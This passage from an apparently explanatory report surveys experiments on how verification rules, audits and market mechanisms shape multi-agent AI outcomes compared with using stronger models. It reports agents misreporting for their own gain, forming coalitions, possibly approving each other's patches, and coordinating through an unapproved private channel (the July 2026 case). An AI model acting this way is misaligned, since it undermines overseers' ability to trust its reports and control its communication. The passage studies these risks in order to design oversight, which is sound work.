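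Han ran a series of experiments on this plan and defined two quantities. Γ is the gain from the rule with a valid signal minus the gain with a broken one. The crossover, C, is the score of a weaker model with the rule minus the score of a stronger model without it. Suppose a small model on its own is right on 70% of patches, rising to 85% with real reruns and 73% with reruns of the wrong patch. Γ is then 15 − 3, or 12 points. If a larger model is right on 80% of patches without the rule, C is 85 − 80, or 5 points in the rule's favour.

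A rule can have a large Γ without being useful. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time with or without the reruns, but only 60% of the time when it relies on logs from the wrong patch. Its Γ would be 0 − (−30), or 30 points, although the rule never helped it. Han therefore counts a rule as better than a stronger model only if both quantities are positive.

### Scattered evidence and false agreement

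The table gives Han's main comparisons in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered evidence: 8B model with the rule minus 70B model without it | +58 | 44 to 72 |
| False consensus: 8B model with the rule minus 70B model without it | +68 | 55 to 81 |
| One false report: check against the source minus check of the format | +50 | 30 to 70 |
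| Simulated reporters: 10% audit minus more capable reporters without an audit | +13.5 | 9.6 to 17.5 |
| Stored reports: 25% audit minus no audit | +33.3 | 21.7 to 45.0 |

The 8B model is Llama 3.1 and the 70B model is Llama 3.3, both from 2024. Each of the first two comparisons used 50 test cases. In the scattered-evidence task, one of 12 options is right, and each of 16 cards states a constraint, for example that the answer is neither K nor E. No agent is dealt enough cards to work out the answer alone. Under the rule, each agent copies its cards into a fixed form, a program checks the copies against the cards, and a final agent receives the combined table.

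When four agents each held four different cards, the table covered all 16 and the small model was always right. Accuracy fell to 26% with three agents holding two cards each, and the table was never enough to determine one answer. The procedure was the same, so the gain came from combining the evidence. The 70B model had the same cards and as many calls, but no combined table. As Han says, this doesn't mean that small models beat large ones, because no model can use a constraint it never receives. Sometimes the simplest remedy is to show one capable agent all the evidence, which also changes who may see what.

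In the false-consensus task, several reports repeat one misleading cue. Voting, repeated sampling and debate all preserve the mistake, as happens when five agents have all read the patch author's summary. Under the rule, a program checks each claim against the original record, so repeating a claim doesn't make it more likely to be accepted.

A more tightly controlled test changed a single report, reversing a constraint but keeping the right format. The final agent then received either everything in the right format or only what matched the source. Checking against the source instead of checking only the format raised accuracy by 50 points. Han also compared the source-checked version with a transcript that had never contained the false report. Their accuracy differed by 6.7 points even though the prompts were identical, so differences of that size in this test are noise.

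These checks are easier than most real ones because the program has the original record and can detect a false copy. The patch group's test suite exposes only 80% of wrong verdicts, and many reports have no record to compare with.

### Audits of simulated reporters

Han tested incentives in a simulation where some agents may report an option that benefits them instead of what their evidence shows. Without an audit, the group was right in 26.5% of cases and chose the self-serving option in 67.6%. Auditing 10% of reports raised accuracy to 53.5% and reduced the self-serving share to 39.8%. Without an audit, increasing the reporters' capability setting from 0.55 to 0.65 raised accuracy to only about 40%.

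Auditing 10% of reports can't deter lying by itself. Under the earlier condition for repeated honesty, a caught liar must lose at least ten times what a false report gains, even if every audit of a false report exposes it. The result therefore depends on how severe the simulated sanctions are and how the simulated agents respond to them.

When audits could not reveal false reports, all four levels of sanction raised accuracy by exactly 0.00. This follows from the design, because Han used the same random numbers with and without sanctions, and no sanction was ever applied. The test confirms that the simulation works as intended, and the same logic would hold for any real group in which checkability is zero.

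In a further test, a language model chose answers using stored reports from the simulation. Auditing a quarter of the reports raised its accuracy on 60 questions from 46.7% to 80.0%. Rearranging the accepted reports into a summary table had no detectable effect, with or without the audit, so the improvement came from changing which reports the model received.

It is still unknown whether real language models would respond to the audits. In a pilot with Llama and Mistral models, the agents made no false reports in 2,400 decisions, so there was nothing to deter, and Han stopped the experiment there as planned. Models do misreport under other prompts, as the sellers in the simulated marketplace did under competitive pressure. The pilot's prompts may not have given the agents a reason to misreport. If so, a fair test of deterrence would start from a setting like that marketplace.

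### When a stronger model makes the rule redundant

Han also tested three newer models on three tasks in which the raw prompt contained everything they needed to do the rule's job themselves. In one, later observations replace earlier ones, and the rule keeps the record current. In another, credentials show which agent to ask about which subject. The third involves reports from agents that may have something to gain.

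Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no more from a valid rule than from a broken one in any of the three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do part of the work without the rule, while DeepSeek V3.2 still depended on it heavily. But these results come from only ten cases per task, so a rule that made no difference in any of the ten could still matter in about a quarter of all cases. The three tasks also didn't include scattered evidence or false consensus, so the 58-point and 68-point results rest mainly on two models from 2024.

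Size alone doesn't determine how much a model gains. In an earlier panel, the gain Γ for keeping the record current was 15 points for Qwen 9B, 15 for Mistral 24B and 30 for Qwen 235B. Only the largest model's gain was distinguishable from zero.

Trained components can replace rules too. On 300 questions whose answers require several passages of text, a hand-written rule that follows links between names found more of the needed passages than keyword search did, by 13.5 percentage points (interval 9.8 to 17.2). A model trained to pick passages then beat the rule by 7.0 points (3.6 to 10.4). Finding more evidence didn't reliably produce better answers, with an estimated gain of 7.9 points (−14.3 to +30.2). When Han presented the same passages in different formats, models did 6.7 points worse with the rule's linked format than with a plain ordered list.

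The same rule can thus be useful, redundant or mildly harmful, depending on what the agents could do without it. Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks in a single-author preprint, and some of the panels are very small. It is more useful for identifying which rules a better model might replace than for predicting what will happen. The likely candidates are rules that only sort information the agents can already see, rather than rules that supply information they lack.

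### How a rule's value changes as agents improve

A rule doesn't always become less valuable as agents get better. Suppose five agents would all copy the patch author's summary, and a new rule requires each agent to test the patch independently before a majority vote. The table assumes that the summary is as accurate as one agent's test.

| Accuracy of one agent | Five copies of the summary | Five independent tests | Gain from the rule |
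|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 4 points |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 14 points |
| 76% | 76% | 91% | 15 points |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| 95% | 95% | 99.9% | 5 points |

Up to an accuracy of about 76%, improving the agents makes the rule more valuable, because each independent test contributes better evidence. Economists call such inputs complements. Beyond that point they become substitutes, since few errors remain for the rule to prevent. Even at 95%, however, the rule cuts wrong verdicts from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 860. If the patches control payments, those last five points may be worth more than the earlier fifteen. (This assumes that strong agents err independently, which the tests of panels of AI reviewers make doubtful.)

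Some rules work only if agents are good enough to use them. In *Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Alpha Discovery*, Kumar studied how to combine the judgements of several model-driven investors. He found that a change that looks like an improvement can lower performance if the program setting the weights is too weak. The patch group would have a similar problem if it required R to justify every verdict with a new test and R wrote useless tests.

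Better reasoning can also make incentive rules work more as intended. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines rules that match participants with one another and are meant to make stating honest preferences the best strategy. It reports that language models follow this strategy more consistently than people do, but concludes that markets of such agents may need stricter protection against manipulation than human markets. Agents that can understand why honesty is their best strategy under one rule may also notice when a different rule rewards lying.

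### One economy, five sets of trading rules

Other researchers have kept the agents fixed and changed one rule, without testing whether using a stronger model instead would have worked as well. *Artificial Institutions* does this with a market of four buyers and four sellers. The good is worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers, and selling it costs the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best three trades create a gain of 120, and the price determines how buyers and sellers split it.

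The models traded under five sets of rules. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In posted-offer and posted-bid markets, one side names prices and the other accepts or declines. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept the best standing offer or post their own. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side makes one proposal. The table gives the percentage of the possible gain that the traders achieved, averaged over ten markets of five periods each.

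| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

GPT-5 mini did better in a call market than GPT-5 did under any of the other four rules, which is the kind of crossover Han looks for. In a call market, traders only have to state what they would pay or accept, and the program handles the rest. The call market was the best rule on average, but not for every model. Sonnet 4.5 did 17.6 points better in the continuous double auction than in the call market, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did 64.8 points worse.

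One can also calculate the most that better judgement could achieve under a given rule. If buyers and sellers are paired at random, they would achieve only about 84% of the possible gain on average even if they always offered their true values and costs, because some pairs can't trade profitably and others are poorly matched. The traders can't remove that 16-point loss by learning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 81%, was already close to the limit, so replacing it with a stronger model would achieve little unless the rule changed. GPT-5, at 57%, lost far more through its own offers than through the pairing.

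The patch group can do the same calculation before it buys a better model. If R sees only half of the changed files, and faults are equally likely in either half, even a perfect R will miss half of the faults. In that case, the group should change the rule about access first.

*House Rules*, a 2026 ICML paper, studies rules closer to those in this report. Its agents play in a poker tournament, trade code and talk in a public chat. They made 12.2 purchases in three hours with public reviews of the code, but only 2.5 without them. When the reviews stayed and buyers could pay nothing, purchases rose to 32.0. In every case the agents were prompted to cooperate, so the change in conduct came from the rules. However, more purchases don't necessarily mean better code, and neither comparison included a stronger model without the rule.

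*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* argues more broadly that governance structure affects corruption among AI agents more than the choice of model does, though only for models that are not already at the top or bottom of the scale. It also reports that light safeguards did not consistently prevent severe failures.

### Valid rules that make agents behave worse

In the experiments so far, a rule with a valid signal mostly helped or did nothing. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) shows that such a rule can also do harm when agents have conflicting goals. Three agents share 12 units of resources and choose how much to contribute to a common fund. The prompt tells each agent to survive and become the richest. If the fund reaches its target within three rounds, the survivors keep what they have left. If it falls short, a rule determines who is eliminated.

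Chen changed only this rule and ran 33,924 games with seven models across 228 combinations of resources and targets. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated. Under the first rule, the game eliminates no agents until the last round, then eliminates all of them if the fund is short.

| Model | All at the end | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
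| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |

Changing the rule moved the figure by 22 to 58 points within each model. No rule was safest for all seven models. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the most dangerous for four others. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 combinations.

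These results limit Han's account. The game always identifies the poorest agent correctly, so the signal is perfectly valid and the sanction always applies, yet the rule gives the other agents a reason to let the group fail. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. If nobody contributes in the first round, the poorest agent is eliminated, and the other two can still meet the target with their 11 units. They could have contributed the same amount in the first round and kept all three agents in the game.

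More capable models did not form safer groups either. Averaged over the five rules, groups of GPT-4.1 nano agents lost 11% of their members, and groups of GPT-5.1 agents lost 49%. The seven models differ in much more than capability, but the pattern makes sense in a game where each agent is told to end up richer than the others, because better reasoning about one's own advantage can harm the group. In Han's frontier tests, by contrast, the model that made the final decision had no interest of its own.

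The wording of the rule also mattered. In single-round games, GPT-5.1 groups eliminated a poorest agent 81% of the time when the prompt named the poorest as the one to be eliminated. When Chen omitted that sentence but kept the payoffs the same, the rate fell to 22%, and average first-round contributions rose from 29% to 129% of the target. In three-round games, where the agents could infer the hidden rule from the first elimination, omitting the sentence lowered the rate only from 87% to 65%. Keeping the sentence but giving the agents a cooperative goal lowered it almost as much, to 68%.

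The agents in this game can't communicate, so the results may not carry over to groups that exchange reports. Still, the patch group should be careful with a rule such as "after a failed release, the agent with the lowest score loses its rights". The other agents would keep their rights whenever a release failed, so they might have little reason to warn about it. A rule that penalises whoever approved the faulty patch avoids this problem.

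Together, these experiments don't establish whether rules or models matter more. In *Artificial Institutions*, average results differ by 32 points between the best and worst rules and by 24 between the best and worst models. In Chen's game, the difference is larger between models (39 points) than between rules (26 points). Both comparisons depend on which rules and models each experiment included.

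### Changing the rules, then changing the minds

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, studied both the inhabitants and the rules of one simulated mining settlement. They first kept the inhabitants fixed and changed how the settlement judged evidence. The inhabitants in this part were simple programs, not language models.

Saboteurs cut the supports of a mine wall at night, and the wall collapsed days later. A tribunal, also a program, had to determine the cause, but its examiners didn't look closely at walls that people already believed were failing. A new rule required each warning to include the previous reading, so the examiners looked closely when a wall had gone suddenly from safe to failing. Across 107 cases, false accusations fell from 44 to 4 and correct findings rose from 35 to 75. The number of unresolved cases stayed at 28, so the improvement didn't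 come from leaving more cases undecided.

The settlement's stock of beliefs was less useful as evidence. When the examiners could not read any physical marks, a tribunal that consulted those beliefs blamed an innocent party in 60 of 102 cases. A tribunal without access to them blamed nobody and left all 102 unresolved. But when Marsden and colleagues added a truthful eyewitness, access to beliefs raised the number of correctly named saboteurs in nine of eleven runs. A rule that always excluded inhabitants' beliefs would therefore have prevented false accusations in the first setting, but reduced the number of saboteurs caught in most runs of the second.

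The next experiment kept the rules fixed but changed how the inhabitants made decisions. Five inhabitants had ordinary duties such as hauling ore, and a program checked every action against the state of the settlement, refusing invalid ones with a reason. Replacing the simple inhabitants with DeepSeek V4 Flash raised accepted actions in a quiet run from 16–18 to 321–429. In another test, simple inhabitants that believed one false message made about 900 useless attempts per run, all of which the program refused. Inhabitants told to distrust the source made none.

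Here the rules protected the shared record whatever the inhabitants believed, but how much useful work they did and how much effort they wasted depended on their judgement. The same should be true of the patch group. Software can reject every verdict that lacks a test log, however poor R's reasoning is, but it can't make R think of the test that would expose a fault.

The protection against false claims needs a harder test. DeepSeek V4 Flash claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty, and every claim was true, so there was nothing for the check to reject. Marsden and colleagues also did not let a capable agent look for ways around the rules, and they never changed the rules and the minds at the same time.

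### Rules that agents make themselves

Capable agents may also change which rules apply in practice. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had coding agents compete for time on one shared machine. Each agent had its own programs to rebuild, its own deadline and a budget of credits to bid with. The prompt made bids the main way to decide who went first, but the agents could also negotiate in private.

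In more than 1,500 recorded runs with eight models, agents made promises, cited precedents and sometimes gave up a good position to keep an earlier deal. One agent let a lower bidder go first because its own rule was to yield to colleagues near their deadlines. Newer frontier models developed such rules more than older or lightweight ones, and the rules lasted only when agents could remember earlier tasks. Some agents formed coalitions that gave machine time to a favoured partner over others with similar claims.

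Upgrading the agents can change both their intelligence and their institutions, which complicates the choice between the two. If the patch group installs better models, two of them might agree to approve each other's patches whenever one is short of time. The official rules would stay the same, but a "works" verdict would be weaker evidence. Törnberg likewise warns that formal rules can lead to collective organisation that their designers did not intend.

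Written rules also apply only to the channels they cover. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 case mentioned earlier, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through a channel nobody had approved.

An admission rule can keep messages from a private channel out of the official record, but it can't undo their effect on an agent that has already read them. If agent R privately persuades agent S that a patch works, S may submit that conclusion as its own, and the record will show two seemingly independent verdicts. Restricting private channels reduces the risk. Where a restriction fails, the group depends on S to question the message, or at least to run the patch before repeating R's claim.
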